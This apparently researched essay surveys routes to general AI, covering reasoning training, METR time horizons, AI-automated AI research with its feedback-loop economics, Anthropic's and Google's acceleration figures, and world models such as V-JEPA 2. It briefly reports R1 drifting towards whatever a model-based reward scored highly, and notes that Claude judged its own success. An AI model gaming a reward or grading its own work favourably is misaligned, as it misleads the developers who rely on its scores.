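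An agent is a model that runs in a loop and can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. In a typical team of agents, one splits up the job, assigns the parts to others, and combines their results. Each agent has its own working text. This works well for searching a thousand files but helps much less when every step depends on the one before. If one agent makes a mistake that goes unnoticed, all the others can end up relying on it. Genewein and colleagues mention a system in which agents run tournaments to compare hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs, and they list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence. Companies also use agents for AI research.

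Falling prices make all of this more practical. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen since 2023. One is 5- to 10-fold a year, and the other averages 13-fold a year. They cautiously estimate that the underlying cost of computing has fallen fourfold a year, and attribute the rest of the drop to competition and better ways of serving customers. A task that costs $1,000 today would cost $40 in two years at the fivefold rate and about $6 at the 13-fold rate. These prices are for a fixed level of ability. The price of the best available answer may not fall, because customers can spend the savings on longer reasoning and more attempts.

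### Does the training add ability?

The olympiad result raises the awkward possibility that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding answers that pretraining had already put within its reach. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a measure called pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a problem will usually fail at *k* = 1, but at *k* = 128 it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

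They compared base models, most of them with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained versions solved more problems, as expected. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. Training had apparently concentrated the models' attempts on approaches that usually work, so they tried fewer unusual approaches that occasionally succeed.

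Lucky guesses could explain such a result, since AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest AIME problems. In five of the six clear cases, the base model had produced at least one valid argument. They also found that distillation, which trains a small model on reasoning written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the small model could solve.

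The table of advantages helps to explain their finding, because a question the model fails in all 16 attempts does not push it in any direction. One remedy is to start with easier questions until the model can sometimes answer the harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. The amount of training may also matter. One of the coding models that Yue and colleagues examined was trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

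On long tasks, there is also little practical difference between drawing out an ability and adding one. If a proof has 200 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, its chance of completing the proof is 1 in 2^200, and no feasible number of attempts would find it. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the chance becomes 13%. The base model could already produce each step, but it had no practical chance of producing the whole proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large *k* even random tokens would eventually produce a solution, which is why they stopped at about a thousand attempts. Their result is good evidence about short problems.

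### How far more training goes

Pretraining had a scaling law years before reinforcement learning had anything similar. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for one. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

*R* is the average reward, in effect the share of problems solved, and *R₀* is its value before training. *C* is the computing spent on reinforcement learning, and *C_mid* is the amount that achieves half the possible gain. *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs, and *R_max* is the ceiling. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and *B* is 1. It reaches 40% at *C_mid*, about 56% with ten times as much computing, and 59.6% with a hundred times as much. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the later results closely matched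 the curve that Khatri and colleagues had extrapolated.

The ceiling depends on the model and training method, so it can move. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (a 2024 survey, since updated) reports that longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed the early gains. A larger model helped most, and matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This gives Google and others a reason to go back to larger base models, since beyond a certain point more reinforcement learning does little for a small one. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studied the published curves for OpenAI's reasoning models in 2025, was more pessimistic. He concluded that multiplying reinforcement-learning compute raised scores much more slowly than multiplying inference compute by the same factor, which would leave users paying for much of the improvement with every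 question.

Such arguments led some forecasters to expect only a temporary burst of progress. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training budgets, so companies could multiply it quickly, but once it takes up half the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026, predicted for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already noted that large increases in reinforcement learning had sped up progress somewhat but had not produced a very large jump. Both judged progress by the length of tasks that models can finish.

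### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's *50% time horizon* is the time that skilled people typically need for the tasks it completes half the time. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They earned extra for speed or success and had up to eight hours, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR then gave the tasks to the models, with no time limit, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

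P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for a task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's probability of success is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work in human time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person 12 hours.

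| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 196 days, or grew a little more than threefold a year, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks. It puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The predicted slowdown has not appeared yet. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the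 end of this year was a horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40, as she recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The models passed her median months before the end of the year.

The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. As of January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Cotra, who now works there, gives a wide 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly exhausted the tasks available at the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reran the numbers in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by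 a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore far easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth was easy for this reason, but that does not explain recent growth, because the models moved past the 2-to-30-minute range in 2025.

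A more serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes the view, held by many people who share the graph, that it means AI will soon replace a large part of the white-collar workforce. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was widening. Part of the gap may come from his method, which converts scores on a general capabilities index into METR's hours, but a factor of 33 is well beyond the uncertainty that ErnestScribbler found. Real work involves vague instructions and consulting colleagues, so a model that can complete a week-long programming task with clear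 specifications may still fail at an afternoon's work without them.

### Proofs and judgment

In mathematics this route has gone further than almost anyone expected in 2024. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs from 2026 that constructed a finite-time blowup proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether a smoothly moving fluid can develop infinite speeds. They also list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum speed-ups, in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. Other runs found and validated nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. These results are hard to explain as recall from pretraining, since nobody had written the solutions down. A machine can check all of them, by verifying a formal proof or running an attack on a security flaw, so developers can reward success in training and pick out the good attempts afterwards.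 DeepMind's AlphaProof already used a proof checker in this way in 2024.

Much skilled work has no such check. Guo and colleagues could not build a reliable reward for writing, and when they used another model to score R1's answers, R1 drifted towards whatever that model scored highly. They therefore limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round. Other feedback is reliable but slow, as when a scientist learns only years later whether a research direction was a good choice.

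The main dispute is over how far skill in checkable work carries over to other work. The early evidence was mixed. Between GPT-4o and o1, accuracy on a set of doctoral-level science questions rose from 60% to 93% in physics but only from 62% to 69% in biology. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a bad sign for any plan to have models supply rewards for work that is hard to check. None of this sets a permanent limit, and developers may find ways to score more kinds of work. But if AGI means matching skilled people across most cognitive tasks, the models of late 2026 fall short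 mainly on work that nobody has found a good way to score.

### What a regulator could see

Reasoning models weaken the link between the size of a training run and what the model can do. With the same weights, o1 scored 74% or 93% on the AIME depending on how much computing went into the answers, and users choose that amount after release. A rule that looks only at training compute, as the main threshold in European law does, would miss this increase. It could also miss a small model that learned its reasoning by distillation from a large one. A regulator could require the company that runs a model to report unusually heavy use by a single customer, but no one can see such use when people run downloaded weights on their own machines. Testing offers the earliest warning, provided that the testers spend generously. If prices keep falling 5- to 13-fold a year, a result that costs $10,000 to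 produce today will cost between $60 and $400 in two years, so an expensive test before release shows what many more people will soon be able to afford. Testers would also need to repeat the test as prices fall and users build better tools around the model.

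## AI systems that do AI research

Today's models still lack lasting memory and do poorly on work that nobody has found a way to score. Fixing these problems may require a method that nobody has invented yet. One route to artificial general intelligence is to build AI systems that can do AI research and let them find whatever is missing. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Companies now plan for a version of this. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, according to an essay on automated research by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

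The plan to reach artificial general intelligence by having AI do the research is somewhat circular, because an AI might need good memory and judgement before it could discover how to give an AI those abilities. It works only if AI can speed up research well before it can do everything a researcher does.

### From faster coding to self-improvement

"AI that builds AI" can mean several things. In *faster engineering*, a person decides what to build and the AI writes the code. In *automated experiments*, a person sets a goal and a measure of success, and the AI proposes changes, tests them and keeps the ones that work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve worked this way in 2025. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that it found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. In full *recursive self-improvement*, the AI also chooses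 the problems and judges the results. It designs and trains its own successor, which then does the same, and no step depends on a person.

The steps that still depend on people limit how much AI can speed up research. If a researcher spends half her time coding, an infinitely fast coding assistant can only double her output, because the rest of her work takes as long as before. If AI takes over 90% of the work, the limit is tenfold. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

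### A model of the feedback loop

Economists who study self-improvement mostly start from some version of this equation:

g = c · R^p · A^(−b)

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do, and *g* is its proportional growth rate. *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *p* describes how much extra effort raises the growth rate. At *p* = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, while a lower value means some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

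*R* depends on hiring while people do the research, but once AI does it, *R* rises with *A*, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(p−b). Progress speeds up if *p* is greater than *b*, slows down if *p* is smaller, and stays exponential if they are equal.

Take *b* = 1. At *p* = 1.2, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. At *p* = 0.8, the growth rate shrinks by the same factor, and each doubling takes about 15% more time. The difference adds up. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, go like this:

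| *p* (with *b* = 1) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 10 years |

At *p* = 1.2 the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them would fit into less than four years, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. No real system can double infinitely many times, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity. They add that nobody knows when the frictions would set in, since AI research has only just begun to be automated.

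Researchers cannot observe *p* and *b* directly, but they can roughly estimate their ratio from past growth. If software has improved at a steady rate, growing research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, *p*/*b* is the logarithm of *A*'s yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of *R*'s. With efficiency tripling each year, the ratio is 1.2 if research effort grew 2.5-fold a year and 0.8 if it grew fourfold. The same record can therefore imply an accelerating loop or a slowing one, depending on whether research effort includes only researchers or also the chips they used.

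The published estimates are correspondingly imprecise. Whitfill and Wu cite 2024 work by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which found it possible that *p* exceeds *b* but relied on imperfect evidence that varied by context. In simulations of the loop published in 2025, the researcher Tom Davidson varied the ratio of *p* to *b* from 0.4 to 3.6. With *b* = 1, each doubling takes about 52% longer than the last at the bottom of that range and about 84% less time at the top.

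Even a slowing loop could start with a burst of rapid progress. Suppose that AI raises research effort tenfold all at once, and that *p* is 0.8 and *b* is 1. The growth rate jumps about 6.3-fold and then declines, but it doesn't return to its old level until the software has become 10,000 times as efficient. For the public and regulators, the size of the initial jump may matter more than whether *p* exceeds *b*.

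### Would a shortage of chips stop the loop?

So far the model has assumed that more AI researchers always means more research. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million brilliant researchers might spend most of their time waiting for their turn. Whitfill and Wu express this with a standard formula from economics:

R = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

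*K* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and *γ* sets the relative importance of the two. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other. (At exactly *σ* = 1 the formula turns into K^γ · L^(1−γ).) The table gives the growth in research effort when labour multiplies and the chips do not, with *γ* at one half:

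| *σ* | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

When *σ* is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, so the loop could accelerate only if *b* were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. When *σ* equals 1, the loop accelerates if (1−γ)·*p* exceeds *b*, and when *σ* is above 1, the condition is again that *p* exceeds *b*.

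One estimate of *σ*, which measures how easily labour and computing power can substitute for each other, is based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over that time, and a larger shift in spending towards chips implies a higher *σ*. The estimate was 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace computing power.

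Another estimate was based on the assumption that only experiments close to the size of the best current models teach researchers anything useful. Such experiments have become more expensive because the models have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. Measuring computing power in units of these experiments gave a *σ* of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

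Both answers come from the same 27 data points, one for each company and year, and neither deserves much confidence. Companies do not publish how much computing they devote to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of each company's training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption practically fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

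Their comparison does show that the main question is whether small experiments are good enough. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who argued in 2025 that a software-driven explosion is plausible, pointed out that better algorithms have made experiments more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. This answers the objection only if researchers can keep their experiments small, because better algorithms improve frontier models and near-frontier experiments in the same proportion. A company that could trust results at a thousandth of full size could run a thousand experiments with the computing needed for one at full size. But this helps only once, unless the AI researchers keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones. Past experience is not especially encouraging. Switching to Chinchilla's training recipe, for example, saved more than twice as much computing on a very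 large model as on a small one.

Later papers have added constraints. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour, data, and computing power for training and running models, any of which could weaken the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that the simple equation combines. More efficient software runs more AI researchers per chip, while more capable software can take over tasks that previously only people could do. As long as some necessary tasks still need a person, running more copies of the AI helps little. That model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can't settle the dispute either.

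The argument applies only to a fixed stock of chips, but companies keep buying more. A compute bottleneck would limit progress to the speed of construction, which is already fast.

### Anthropic's figures

*When AI builds itself* contains the most detailed public figures on one company's use of AI to develop AI. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

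Claude has also become better at vague problems. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation. Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible in about two hours, a job that would normally have taken two to three days. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate reached 76% in May, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier, although Claude also judged whether each session had succeeded.

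Anthropic gives every new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster. But every model started from the same code, and the jump from 3 to 52 in eleven months is impressive for a task with a fixed goal that is scored by running time.

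Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments from early 2026 sessions in which its researchers were investigating an open question with Claude and then took an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

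Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its staff were wrong, so these results don't show that Claude now has better research judgement than they do. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was a good one, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, though it covers just five months and relies on Claude to judge Claude's suggestions.

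The most ambitious test was an entire AI safety research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Results were measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in a total of 800 working hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings with one another, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

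The result did not fully transfer to full-sized production models. This difficulty is central to the compute dispute. Agents can run experiments on small models around the clock, but if the discoveries often fail at scale, large experiments are still needed to identify the ones that work.

The figures show rapid progress in engineering and in experiments with a fixed goal, but much less in deciding which goals are worth pursuing. Anthropic agrees that a large gap remains there, but argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Ideas as important as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), it says, arrive years apart. This is a reasonable description of how the field has advanced, but a weaker argument about AGI, because the missing part may well be one of those rare ideas.

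*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method that would improve results as much as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These early results involve a single method, so they are weak evidence of how soon the models might catch up. They do suggest that in October 2026 the models were much better at improving a given piece of code than at having a new idea about training.

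Outside critics were unimpressed for other reasons. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that AI writing more code shows the technology is helpful, not that it has made a great leap. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train". The article also notes that the essay appeared days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has an obvious reason to make its product sound momentous. That motive justifies asking for outside checks, but it isn't enough to dismiss a test in which successive models optimise the same code.

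### From more code to faster research

Anthropic also asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer, in March 2026, was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR, the evaluation group behind the time-horizon measurements, had already reviewed the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. In METR's own survey, engineers and researchers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in METR (2026), perhaps because they knew how wrong such answers can be.

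In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers brought 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. They made this error about work on projects they knew extremely well, so surveys in which people estimate their own speed-up deserve a lot of suspicion.

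The trial is much weaker evidence about the tools of late 2026. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer AI, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the ten developers who had taken part in the original trial finished their tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include no effect (38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers, and 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones).

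METR considers even these results unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, which are the ones where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task had taken. The real speed-up was probably larger than the trial found, but nobody can tell from this data how much larger.

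Another approach starts from the eightfold increase in code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimated how much more research this implies, given that coding is only part of a researcher's job. In the simplest version of his model, total output equals code output raised to the power *β*, multiplied by all other output raised to the power 1 − *β*, where *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was half and other work went no faster, total output rose to 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its earlier level. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than critical code, and allowing for this lowers the figure to between 2.3 and 2.7.

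The eightfold figure is the weak point. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become wordier to the same degree, the increase in useful code is about 4.4-fold, and the gain per researcher falls to around 2. People also write code they would not have bothered with before, and not all of it is useful. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he says colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

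When researchers become more productive, the company's overall progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because it also depends on chips. In a formula that Kwa takes from the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, the pace of research is labour productivity to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing to the power 0.45. A 2.8-fold gain in productivity per researcher then makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a gain of about 3.5-fold. Computing that triples every year speeds up research by a factor of 1.6 annually, even with no help from AI.

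### Google's doubts and an outside check on Anthropic

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own research. AI was writing most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt. The finding is useful evidence partly because most AI companies would like investors to believe the opposite. It also shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of the speed of research.

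Six weeks later, the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor, but the phrase had a loose meaning here. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, likewise describes techniques that let AI contribute to later versions of itself. By the definitions above, that is faster engineering and automated experiments. The two statements are still in some tension, and the October one is the stronger evidence for the period it covers because it rests on an index and a count of code changes.

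The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

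The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Part of the acceleration is also not visible to outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that view much harder to defend. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-defined tasks. The restriction is important because AI was already strongest on those tasks.

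METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is directly relevant to the dispute over chips, but readers have to take it largely on trust because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic and Google may both be right about themselves, since they use different models and different measures. The lower end of METR's range is close to no acceleration, but AI has probably begun to speed up research at Anthropic by a worthwhile but poorly known amount. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines mainly because of such evidence. A single doubling of the pace cannot show whether the loop will accelerate or slow down, because an initial burst is compatible with either. Finding out would take several generations of models, each arriving measurably faster or slower than the one before.

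### What a regulator could see

Outsiders can see very little of this route. It needs no new building, because the chips that serve customers can also run AI researchers, and the important work happens before any product exists. Companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release, according to Fist and Khan, so a rule that applies only once a model goes on sale would start too late. A compute threshold would miss gains in software efficiency. Warning therefore depends on internal data: scores of unreleased models, the share of research decisions that people still make, and how much computing AI agents spend on experiments. Genewein and colleagues consider tracking such indicators a modest measure with potentially disproportionate benefits. Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for a legal right to these data. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that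 AI had made its research faster, though less than twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a fuller, unpublished version that METR was allowed to read gave a central estimate just below two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An inspector with a legal right to the data would not need the company's permission to publish such a finding. But the inspector would still have to measure the acceleration, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

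## World models learned from video and action

An AI system with a *world model* can predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. A robot with a good one could work out that a glass will fall if it opens its gripper, without having to try it. Supporters of this route think AI has to learn such models from video and physical action, because text leaves out too much. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several meanings, including video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict the results of actions.

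The best-known supporter is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to spend on the idea, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considered large language models a dead end in July 2026.

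### The case against learning from text

LeCun often compares a language model with a four-year-old child, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. This illustrates well how little text there is, but bytes measure information poorly, since most moments of vision nearly repeat the one before. Children born blind also learn how objects behave, with far less data.

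He also argues that video is harder to predict than text. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A network that has to predict each pixel uses much of its capacity on details it can't get right, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. AMI Labs grants in *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) that generative prediction has been "astonishingly successful" for language, but argues that it works badly for data from cameras and other sensors because so much of that data is unpredictable.

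LeCun also wants machines to plan by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the best. In his April 2026 lecture slides, *World Models*, he asks why AI can write code and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear the dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice.

### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative called the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what comes next instead of the pixels. The most fully documented example is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun still worked there. Assran, Bardes and colleagues describe its training in *V-JEPA 2* (2025).

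The training program takes a video clip *y* and removes patches from it to make an incomplete version, *x*. An encoder network, *E*, turns *x* into a long list of numbers called a representation. A predictor network, *P*, then estimates the representation of the missing patches, and training reduces the error:

error = ‖P(m, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here *m* marks where the missing patches were, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The representation can record that a tree is swaying and ignore the individual leaves. But the encoder could also give every video the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect but useless. To prevent this, the target comes from *Ē*, a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the encoder, and training can't adjust *Ē* directly to make the target easier to predict.

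At this stage the model has learned nothing about the effects of its own actions. Meta therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on video of a robot arm, with seven numbers per frame for the position, angle and grip of the arm's hand. The predictor learned to estimate the representation of the next frame from the current one and the arm's movement. The training used no labels for the arm's task or whether it had succeeded.

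To plan, the robot needs a photograph of the goal. The encoder turns the goal and the current camera image into representations, and the program searches for the movement *a* that minimises

‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where *z* is the current representation and *s* is the state of the arm. Suppose a representation had only two numbers and the goal was (4, 5). If the model predicts (3, 5) for one movement and (2, 7) for another, the distances are 1 and 4, so the first movement is better. The real representations have about 360,000 numbers. V-JEPA 2 tries 800 random movements, keeps the best, draws new ones close to them, and goes through ten such rounds. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes another picture, and the search starts again.

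### What V-JEPA 2 could do

Meta trained the encoder, which has about a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video. The robot stage used less than 62 hours of video. Assran and colleagues then tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and ran ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, which learned to imitate more than a million robot demonstrations, and with Cosmos, a video generator that they adapted for planning and tested in one laboratory.

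| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
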